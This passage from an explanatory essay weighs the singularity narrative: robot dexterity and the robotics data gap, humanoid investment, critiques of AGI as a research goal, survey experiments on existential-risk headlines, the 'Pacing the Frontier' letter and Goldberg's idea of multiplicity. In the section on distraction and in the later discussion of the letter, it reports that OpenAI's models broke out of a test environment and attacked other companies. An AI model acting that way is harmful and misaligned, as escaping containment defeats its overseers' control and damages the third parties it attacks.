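However, these counts exaggerate the difference. Twelve words from a vocabulary of 20,000 can form about 4 × 10^51 strings, but nearly all of them are nonsense that nobody writes, so language models can handle even much longer texts. Most postures are useless too. Goldberg himself sees "a glimmer of hope" here, because neural networks can compress an image to 100 or 200 bits and then reconstruct it. If motions turn out to be as compressible, robots will need far fewer examples.

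Goldberg's other explanation, tolerance of error, seems stronger, because robots have learned to do backflips, which also require coordinating many joints. A walking robot can put its foot down slightly wrong and stay upright, and much the same step works on many different arrangements of pebbles. But when a robot picks something up, an error of one millimetre in where it makes contact is often enough to make it drop the object.

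Contact also changes the object. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than handling objects because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a robot grips them. How well the grip holds depends on friction, which varies with surface irregularities too small for a camera to see.

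The robot also can't determine exactly where things are. A drinking glass is mostly transparent, so a camera picks up little more than a few reflections. People's perception and control are imperfect too, but they reach around a glass in a scooping motion, so their closing fingers correct small mistakes. Goldberg studies how to give robots similarly robust grasps. He warns against being impressed by a robot that picks up an egg, because an egg is very hard to crush by squeezing. It is difficult to crack the egg and get the yolk out, as a chef does.

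### The 100,000-year data gap

Many companies hope that robots will learn to handle objects the way language models learned to write. They train vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions in words into commands for the robot's motors. The training examples have to show both what the robot saw and how it moved, and the internet has almost no such data. Companies therefore pay people to perform tasks such as folding a towel repeatedly by steering a robot by remote control, a method called teleoperation.

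Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. By contrast, the largest reported teleoperation dataset amounted to about one year. In his 2026 talk, he put the total for robotics at a few years.

The first figure is easy to check for text. Someone who reads 240 words a minute nonstop gets through about 126 million words a year, or roughly 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is a reasonable size for the training text of a large language model. Goldberg's editorial doesn't give a reading speed, but cites a 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The estimate also includes images, so the number of words behind it may be smaller. Someone who read for only eight hours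 a day would need 300,000 years. These differences are small compared with the gap, which is a factor of tens of thousands.

Goldberg adds that at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years. He can't mean this as a forecast, because the rate is rising. If the stock of data started at one year's worth and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. 10,000 robots working day and night could also record that much in a decade, though it would be expensive.

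A more serious problem is that the comparison measures both kinds of data in time. Nobody knows whether a minute of towel-folding teaches a robot as much as a minute of reading teaches a language model, or whether a robot needs as much data in total. Children learn to handle most household objects within a few years, although evolution gives them a head start.

Robots need varied training data as well as a lot of it. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more data than the largest teleoperation set contains, but nearly all of it concerns packages. He also co-wrote the 150-author paper on Open X-Embodiment, a project that trained robots on 160,000 tasks. He points out that the most common words in the task descriptions are "pick", "move" and "push", and that most of the tasks amount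 to putting one object on top of another.

Researchers have two other large sources of data, simulation and YouTube. Simulated robots can practise flying and walking effectively without wearing out any hardware. Simulation is unreliable for handling objects, because even one that looks realistic can get the friction and the points of contact slightly wrong. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of Goldberg's target, and much of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. But the videos contain no motor commands, and software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future.

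### Tesla, Waymo and the value of more data

At ICRA, Goldberg used self-driving cars to argue that performance depends on more than data. By his rough estimate, Tesla has collected nine billion miles of driving data, 50 times as much as Waymo. Yet Waymo often does better on measures such as how frequently a person has to take over. Friends at Waymo told him the company trains on a lot of data but still relies heavily on conventional engineering.

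Goldberg concedes that the difference between Waymo and Tesla might come from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo uses it, while Tesla relies on cameras. That possibility weakens his argument considerably. Remote staff also help Waymo's cars, so the comparison can't isolate how much engineering contributed. It still counts against the idea that the company with the most data will win, since Tesla has 50 times as much data and is not ahead.

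The same figures suggest that the data gap may be smaller than it sounds. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one car would take about 34,000 years to drive Tesla's nine billion miles and about 700 years to drive Waymo's. Waymo has therefore put driverless taxis on the road with less than 1 per cent of 100,000 years of data. A robot that handles household objects may need much more data than a taxi, because it has to make contact with objects rather than avoid them. But there is no reason to assume it needs as much as a chatbot.

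Goldberg's remedy is to put conventionally engineered robots to useful work and have them gather data as they do it. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake also argued for a combination in a debate that MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes, saying that robots need data for practical experience and models to interpret it.

### Can a robot learn dexterity by watching?

Brooks thinks the companies are also collecting the wrong kind of data. He is arguing against very large promises. In the summer of 2025, Musk said Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could generate $30 trillion in revenue. In 2026 Huang valued the market for "physical AI" at $50 trillion, according to Goldberg's talk. According to The Robot Report, both men believe humanoids will be able to perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years.

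In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids will do manual jobs as well as people do, and more cheaply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his criticism in *Fortune* while investors were putting billions of dollars into such robots.

Supporters of the robots point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks that learned from raw examples beat systems built on human-written rules. Brooks replies that the examples were not quite raw. Speech engineers cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone companies developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks have a built-in structure that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already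 divided into common words and parts of words. In each case, engineers knew which information to keep, but they have no comparable way to record, store or play back touch.

Yet people rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

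Tesla and the humanoid company Figure are nevertheless training their robots on video. Tesla's workers wear five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. The recordings can show where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip. Brooks also doubts that a robot should learn to map each sensation directly to a movement. He suspects that people follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has begun collecting richer data by attaching a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so a person can work with the robot's fingers. Brooks welcomes this but thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

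The match demonstration is less decisive than Brooks suggests, because the woman did light the match. Her success shows that a skilled controller can manage with much less touch than usual. But she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, so a robot might need touch to learn the task.

Teleoperation also suggests that better software might be enough for serving drinks and folding towels. When Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024, people were apparently controlling them remotely. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough for the job and the software wasn't. Operators of such robots typically receive little or no touch feedback. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who has worked with Brooks, estimates that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is adequate for folding towels but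 far too imprecise for handling matches, and Brooks's argument is much more convincing for such fine work.

Brooks discloses that he has a commercial interest in the question. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over most jobs. Companies that sell humanoids have a much larger interest in people believing that prediction.

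### What humanoid robots could do in 2026

Robots have improved at moving around much faster than at handling objects. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that humanoids at the robot football competition RoboCup had recently begun to fall over less and no longer needed people to follow them around. He credits better hardware and walking controllers trained in simulation and then transferred to real robots.

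Robots have also become better at handling objects. In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Brooks cited the list the same month to illustrate how far robots were from human dexterity. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the tasks. Holson called the speed "wild". The result suggests that a list of things robots can't do may soon be out of date, but it doesn't refute Brooks, whose prediction concerns profitable use.

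But the robots succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, and on almost all the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person. If a robot tried again after each failure, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, it would need on average between 8 and 19 times as long as a person to finish. The robots also needed training on each task. To teach one to turn a sock inside out, the researchers recorded 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data.

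An employer would want a robot that can handle a new object without being trained on it first. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that moved boxes from shelves to a delivery chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer robots were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new item, the company had to train the robot to pick it up, whereas a person could start on it at once.

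In January 2026 Holson set harder tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announcement that anyone had solved any of them. Long jobs are also difficult for robots. Physical Intelligence's most recent model had a memory of up to 15 minutes of its own activity, while a person assembling kitchen cabinets has to keep track of the work for hours. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to provide the long-term planning, so robotics companies can concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes. This could work for jobs that divide neatly into steps, but it will work less well where a worker discovers halfway through a step that the plan was wrong.

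Few humanoids did paid work in 2026. Digital Today reports that in May Figure released footage of its robots sorting parcels for nine days in a row, good evidence of endurance at one repetitive task. In China, robots had started to replace people in hotel deliveries and on some assembly lines, but Allwork.Space found no large-scale adoption beyond pilot projects. Biswas, who works on humanoids himself, thinks they are rarely the right choice today because a robot on wheels is more stable and easier to control. All About Industries reports that experts at ICRA still expected humanoids to become part of working life in the medium term.

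### The vote in Hangzhou

A conference debate gives some idea of how common these doubts are. AIhub's *What’s coming up at #IROS2025?* (2025) lists an October debate in Hangzhou, China, on the motion "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers", with Goldberg as moderator. *Humanoids will soon replace most human workers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a viewpoint on the debate in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg co-wrote it with several of the planned speakers, including Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree.

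According to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, 80 per cent of the audience of about 3,000 voted no before the debate, and 90 per cent did so afterwards.

Nautilus describes the question as whether humanoids would replace most workers by 2050, but the published motion gives no date beyond "soon". The difference matters because someone who thinks robots will take over most jobs in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity, could reasonably reject "soon" in 2025.

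The shift during the debate is also weak evidence about robots. Goldberg attributes it mainly to an economic argument by Andra Keay, of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics. She pointed out that US unemployment had stayed fairly constant through a century that brought the car, the computer and the internet. Cars put blacksmiths and buggy drivers out of work but created jobs in road-building, petrol stations and motels. This is a reason to expect new jobs for people, and it could be right even if robots became very capable, though it is less reassuring if robots can do the new jobs too.

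The first vote is more relevant, because the audience had not yet heard Keay. The interviewer asked Goldberg whether roboticists might share a blind spot, since they want people to take their field seriously without provoking a backlash. He answered that the audience worked with robots and knew their limitations. That experience makes them better judges of what robots can do now than of when future breakthroughs will come. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts predict such dates badly, and AI researchers have recently had to move their own forecasts earlier.

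### Does an intelligence explosion need hands?

A believer in the intelligence explosion can accept everything Goldberg and Brooks say about robots. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and most AI design happens on computers. People can keep building the data centres and installing the chips. In Chalmers's version, an ability such as programming could explode by itself, and whether manual skill rises with it is a separate question. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic did not depend on robots handling objects.

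The data gap Goldberg describes bears directly on stronger predictions, such as Simon's that machines would do any work a man can do, and on AI Impacts' question about machines that beat people at every task. It is not an argument against an intelligence explosion, though 80,000 Hours notes that Goldberg puts little weight on one. Superintelligence usually refers to intellectual tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as making a bed.

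The ability to do physical work would matter more as an intelligence explosion went on. More computing power requires more chip factories and power stations, and people have to build these if robots can't. Software could then keep improving itself, but the factories and power stations it depends on would expand no faster than human workers and conventional machines could build them.

A superintelligent researcher might solve robotics too, but how quickly depends on what is holding robots back. Goldberg thinks the missing breakthroughs might take 10, 20 or 30 years. If the main obstacle is software, as the remotely controlled bartenders suggest, a much better learning method might work with existing robots and far less data. The human brain shows that such a method is possible. If Brooks is right about touch, somebody first has to invent durable sensors and collect experience with real objects,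 and greater intelligence can't speed up the physical events that robots need to learn from.

Robotics could therefore provide an early test of Patel's claim that gains in AI research will spread to everything else. If they do, robots should need less and less new data to learn to handle each unfamiliar object. A robot like Galbot's, which needs training for every new box, is a convenient test case.

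## What does the singularity story do to research, money and public debate?

Despite roboticists' doubts, venture capital firms put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot start-ups in 2026 by the end of November, more than double the previous full-year record, set in 2025. These figures come from the data company Dealroom and are reported in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Few humanoids do paid work yet, so investors are paying mainly for what they expect the robots to do later.

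People act on the singularity narrative long before anyone can know whether the prediction is true. Critics blame the narrative for bad research goals, inflated share prices, public fear and neglect of the harm AI already does. Whether most of these charges are right doesn't depend on whether machines surpass people on Kurzweil's schedule, or at all.

### How expectations attract money

*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the sociology of expectations as the study of how people informally produce and circulate forecasts about science and technology. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give many technical ventures their momentum. Promises matter most before anyone can check whether a product is useful, because the work still needs funding. The University of York's *Expectations Network*, a group of scholars formed in 2002, gives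 stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of fields that relied on visionary claims. As such fields mature, the early hype often proves far out of proportion to the results.

A forecast first persuades a few investors and students. Their money and work produce some results, which make the forecast more credible and draw in more people. Eventually some join because they are afraid of being left out, whether or not they believe the forecast. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, calls expectations "performative" as new fields form, meaning that they help to create what they describe. Moore's law is a likely example. The chip industry kept pace with it only by adding people and money, and companies probably wouldn't have done that if they hadn't expected chips to keep improving.

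Expectations can also distort research by drawing money toward one approach and away from others. The neglected approaches then look unpromising partly because so few people have worked on them.

Belief in the singularity can attract money for more researchers and chips, which could bring AGI forward by years, but it can't stop ideas from getting harder to find.

Some of the money invested in humanoid robots is going towards closing Goldberg's data gap. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that humanoid makers are building "robot gyms" and giving people goggles and gloves to record their movements. If this works, the investors' expectations will have been partly self-fulfilling. The process is slow because, as Goldberg has pointed out, eight hours of such work yields only eight hours of data. Jinga is not a neutral source, because Dexory sells data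 that its own robots collect.

The $12 billion doesn't prove that humanoids will work, or even that the investors think so. An investor might buy shares in a start-up valued at $1 billion, believing that it has a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $50 billion and will otherwise fail. Its expected value would be $2.5 billion, so the shares would be a good bet even though the company would probably fail. Other investors may only be hoping to sell to someone more optimistic.

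The figures also don't show that the singularity narrative attracted the money. People can invest in robots because they expect them to provide cheap factory labour, without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### Is AGI a bad goal for the field?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of what the singularity story does to research. This position paper, by sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, identifies six "traps" that prevent the field from choosing its goals well and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

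| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume that they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Crediting a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence |
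| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goal people adopt, whatever its merits | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Papers that promise "generality" without saying which of at least eight meanings they intend |
| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts from other fields, have no say in the goals | A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate $100 billion in profits |

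OpenAI's public definition of AGI most clearly illustrates the charge that the singularity narrative steers research towards replacing people. The definition requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company with this target measures progress by how many jobs its systems could do better than the people who now do them. A tool that made nurses much better at their work, but was useless without a nurse, would bring the company no closer to its target.

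Employers wanted to save on wages long before anyone talked about AGI, though, so companies might build similar systems without the narrative. Some of the paper's examples also fit its argument badly. To show how a field can pick the wrong goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades when most researchers neglected deep learning while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. But expert systems were built for narrow tasks, so dropping AGI as a goal would not have prevented that mistake, and a few people with a grander ambition might have corrected it sooner.

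The paper argues convincingly that "AGI" is vague and that AI research has all six problems. It also claims that AGI talk makes those problems worse, but showing this requires a comparison with similar research that has other goals, which the paper doesn't include.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them, and divide resources such as computing power more evenly among many goals and methods. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. Meredith Morris and colleagues, for example, have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the official levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this approach avoids some of the traps and that they can't rule out better attempts, but they answer that people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives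 the field a unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals.

If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This seems to lead back into the first trap, because everyone in the field could agree to it and mean something different. A developer of fully automated factories, for example, would say that cheap goods benefit human beings. The advice to be specific is better than this proposed goal.

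### Prophecy and profit

Another charge is that the singularity is a religious idea in technical language. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular science books about robotics and AI, where they acquire scientific authority. Moravec's idea that people might transfer their minds into machines closely matches the third. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream among today's technologists, who promise that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from the body.

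The comparison suits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than Good or Chalmers. Good argued for an intelligence explosion but promised neither paradise nor new bodies, and he was unsure whether his machine's value would be positive or negative. Chalmers numbers his premises and says which one he thinks an opponent should reject.

Eden complains that people who dismiss such arguments as cultish make the debate look illegitimate. He has a point, because a resemblance to religion might explain why people believe a bad argument, but a critic still has to show that the argument is bad. Hopes of defeating disease also have a long religious history, and doctors now cure many diseases.

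The commercial charge is more pressing because so much money depends on the answer. In the week Anthropic was due to list its shares, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, called the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Salvaggio, who also wrote the paper on AGI with fifteen others, noted that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He described METR's assessment of the company's research speed as a report commissioned by Anthropic from an organization with close ties to the industry. Despite the word "commissioned", Anthropic did not pay for the report, but METR does depend on the company for access.

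The writer Adam Becker extends the charge to people who warn about AI. He writes, in a passage quoted by Religion News Service, that people who predict superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. On this view, warning that a company's product might end the world makes the product sound very powerful.

Besides discussing motives, Salvaggio argues that training on problems with automatically checkable answers explains many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, and that these gains may not carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement requires. He also thinks repeated improvement needs varied input, which a large group of agents can't supply if they are all copies of one model. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

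As evidence, he describes an experiment that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference. Those researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback or recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. These results are evidence against fully automated research in mid-2026, though current systems that fail this test can still speed up research that people direct. The strength of these objections does not depend on Anthropic's commercial interests.

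A company's financial interest in a claim affects how strongly its word counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is about to take over AI research, and then a company announces that it is. If the company would be 90 per cent likely to announce this when it was true and 10 per cent likely when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 79 per cent. If the company would be 90 per cent likely to announce it either way, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. The profit motive can make the announcement useless as evidence, but the reader would need evidence against the claim itself to go below 30 per cent.

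The same rule applies to the sceptics. Brooks sells wheeled robots, but that doesn't make him wrong about humanoids. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word, so Anthropic's redactions in the METR report are a better target for critics than its share price.

### Does the story frighten people?

In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, Goldberg called "singularity" a very misleading term that creates a lot of fear among ordinary people because it suggests that computers will suddenly take over. He dislikes "superintelligence" for the same reason and offers his own idea, multiplicity, as an antidote with more positive associations.

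He doesn't cite any measurements of this fear. Whether it does harm also depends partly on whether the prediction is true. A trainee who gives up carpentry expecting robots to do it soon loses a career if the robots don't arrive, but benefits from the early warning if they do. So a critic who wants people to stop frightening workers with the singularity has to give some reason to think it is unlikely or distant. Goldberg's data gap is such a reason for manual work, but programmers can take much less comfort from it.

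### Testing the distraction charge

Many critics say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it along with critics in the *Washington Post* who thought that claims of existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) sounded "closer to a religion than research". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were also concerned about distraction, and one remarked that a scenario that is easy to describe vividly doesn't necessarily pose the greatest risk.

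Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online survey experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. Between February and June 2024, 10,800 people took part, each only once: 3,000 Americans in the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times*. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. The third study asked separately whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome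 was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

People who read headlines about existential risks generally didn't rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing, as we would expect if doom distracted them. The headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm didn't fall, and in the first study they rose slightly. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

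One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this just missed the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but the third study did not replicate it.

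These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. However, they measured opinions after participants had briefly seen the news once, and those participants had already lived through more than a year of headlines about ChatGPT. The experiments also can't show whether alarming predictions divert research money or parliamentary time from other problems. People can worry about two problems at once, but money or time spent on one can't be spent on the other. Critics concerned about funding and legislation could therefore accept the results and keep their objection, though they would need evidence about budgets.

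Present and future risks are also becoming harder to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies. The attacks did immediate damage, and they were a small-scale example of what people who worry about superintelligence had been warning about.

### From the 2009 panel to "Pacing the Frontier"

AI researchers first responded to the singularity story as a profession in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, gathered leading researchers at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering, during a moratorium on some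 of their own research. The AI researchers felt no such urgency, and many said they found their field's progress disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term challenges. Another subgroup listed some of those challenges, including privacy, malicious software that learns, and the design of systems that explain their reasoning and work well with people. Some panellists still wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely it was.

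Eden and colleagues reprinted the report in 2012 as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, together with a reply. The panel was sceptical of the singularity and the reply's author took it seriously, but they agreed about machines working alongside people and so could support the same research. The reply's author considered better tools for collaboration the most important way to ensure a good outcome.

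In a talk titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. In 2014, Horvitz described a longer project that grew out of the panel, the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. By 2025, the Future of Life Institute had collected over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

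On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and a week later there were more than 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warn that automating AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

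Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that the signatories want help with. Suppose that two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with the outcome they like less. They could avoid this if each could verify that the other had slowed down, as countries do under arms-control treaties. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) cites experts who say the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once.

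The letter shows that belief in an intelligence explosion also motivates people to work on restraint. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of the signatories' reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is racing towards an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and has to coordinate to survive. His colleague Jason Wolfe pointed out that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. These ideas come from Good, who used them in 1965 to argue for building the machine early.

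The signatories don't all agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, called the letter too soft on the danger of extinction.

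The signatories are also a small minority. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that puts them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, with staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn. People who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it, but the letter doesn't show that the industry as a whole expects the explosion.

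Becker's followers could reply that the letter is more advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and for now they give up nothing by doing so. Rules that bind everyone might also suit the companies already in the lead. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. People don't usually hide their names when they are promoting their employer, so some of these signatories probably thought signing was risky. OpenAI had also just paused some of its own training after the break-ins, which was a bigger sacrifice than endorsing a letter.

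The US congressman Josh Gottheimer soon backed the letter in a statement titled *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), which called for clear, mandatory rules. He cited break-ins that had already happened, so those incidents may have persuaded him more than the forecast did.

Expectations can also help prevent what they predict. Chalmers listed a decision not to go ahead among the "defeaters" that could stop an intelligence explosion, but the officers he met at West Point doubted that their government would ever make that decision. The signatories want governments to have the means to carry it out. If governments develop those means and use them in time, fear of an intelligence explosion will have helped to prevent one, and the prediction will later look like another failed forecast.

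## What is Goldberg's multiplicity?

In *Multiplicity*, Ken Goldberg proposes that diverse combinations of people and machines "work together to solve problems and innovate". He offers this as a realistic alternative to the singularity and would prefer the field to aim for it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", by contrast, want to control how quickly AI research becomes automated.

Goldberg is both an artist and a roboticist, and he was connecting crowds to machines twenty years before he named the idea. In 1995 he created the Telegarden, a planter with an industrial robot arm in the middle. Nautilus' *Robots Can't Dance* (2015) reports that more than 100,000 people visited it through a web page. They could water the plants remotely and earn a seed of their own, and some asked others to look after their plants while they were away.

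Goldberg proposed multiplicity in January 2015 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, during a debate on whether machines would make better decisions than people. In an interview the following month, Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let’s talk Multiplicity* (2015), he said that the idea built on research into collective intelligence in people and ensemble learning in machines. An ensemble combines the outputs of different models or judges into one answer. He presented the idea to a wider audience in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2017. *Robots and the return to collaborative intelligence*, his January 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a renewed trend towards robots that work safely with people. His longer essay *Multiplicity* cites that comment, so he can't have finished the essay much before January 2019.

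Goldberg's wording changed over the years. NextDraft's *Life Among the Machines* quotes an early version in which people ask the important questions and then work with machines to answer them. The essay's definition leaves open who asks and who answers. In an interview with Rotman Management (2020), Goldberg instead discussed "complementarity", in which AI relieves people of drudgery and gives them more time for what they do best. He also said that people were far superior to machines in general intelligence and dexterity. Multiplicity doesn't depend on that claim, because a judge who differs from the others can improve a group's answer even if the others are individually better.

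### Where the people are in a search engine

Goldberg's idea has four parts: a group of people, a group of machines, diversity within each group, and a continuing flow of human input. Goldberg, in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, illustrates them with Google's search engine, which has to find the relevant documents among billions when someone types a word or two. The process works roughly like this:

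1. People write web pages and link to other pages, which shows what they consider worth reading.
2. A variety of algorithms, running on a variety of computers, use the pages and links to rank the results.
3. A user clicks on some results and skips others.
4. The search engine treats those choices as feedback and adjusts its rankings for later users.

People therefore enter the system twice, as authors and as searchers, and neither group ever stops contributing.

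Recommender systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix, need continuing human input. They group people with similar tastes and offer each person what the others enjoyed. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla like the same nine films, and Ana and Ben also like a tenth. The system suggests the tenth to Carla and records whether she watches it. If everyone stopped clicking, the system could not predict who might enjoy a film released tomorrow, and it would keep recommending films to Carla based on her old tastes. Goldberg concludes that without human input, such systems "would quickly become outdated and deteriorate".

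He is right about that, but it doesn't show that people contribute a skill that machines lack. The recommender needs Carla's clicks because it predicts what Carla wants, and even a superintelligent film critic would have to find that out. A program that plays Go doesn't need anyone's opinion about who won, so it would play just as well if people never gave it more data. Patel argues that AI research resembles Go because a machine can easily check its own results. If so, a recommender's decay is weak evidence about whether self-improving AI would get worse without people.

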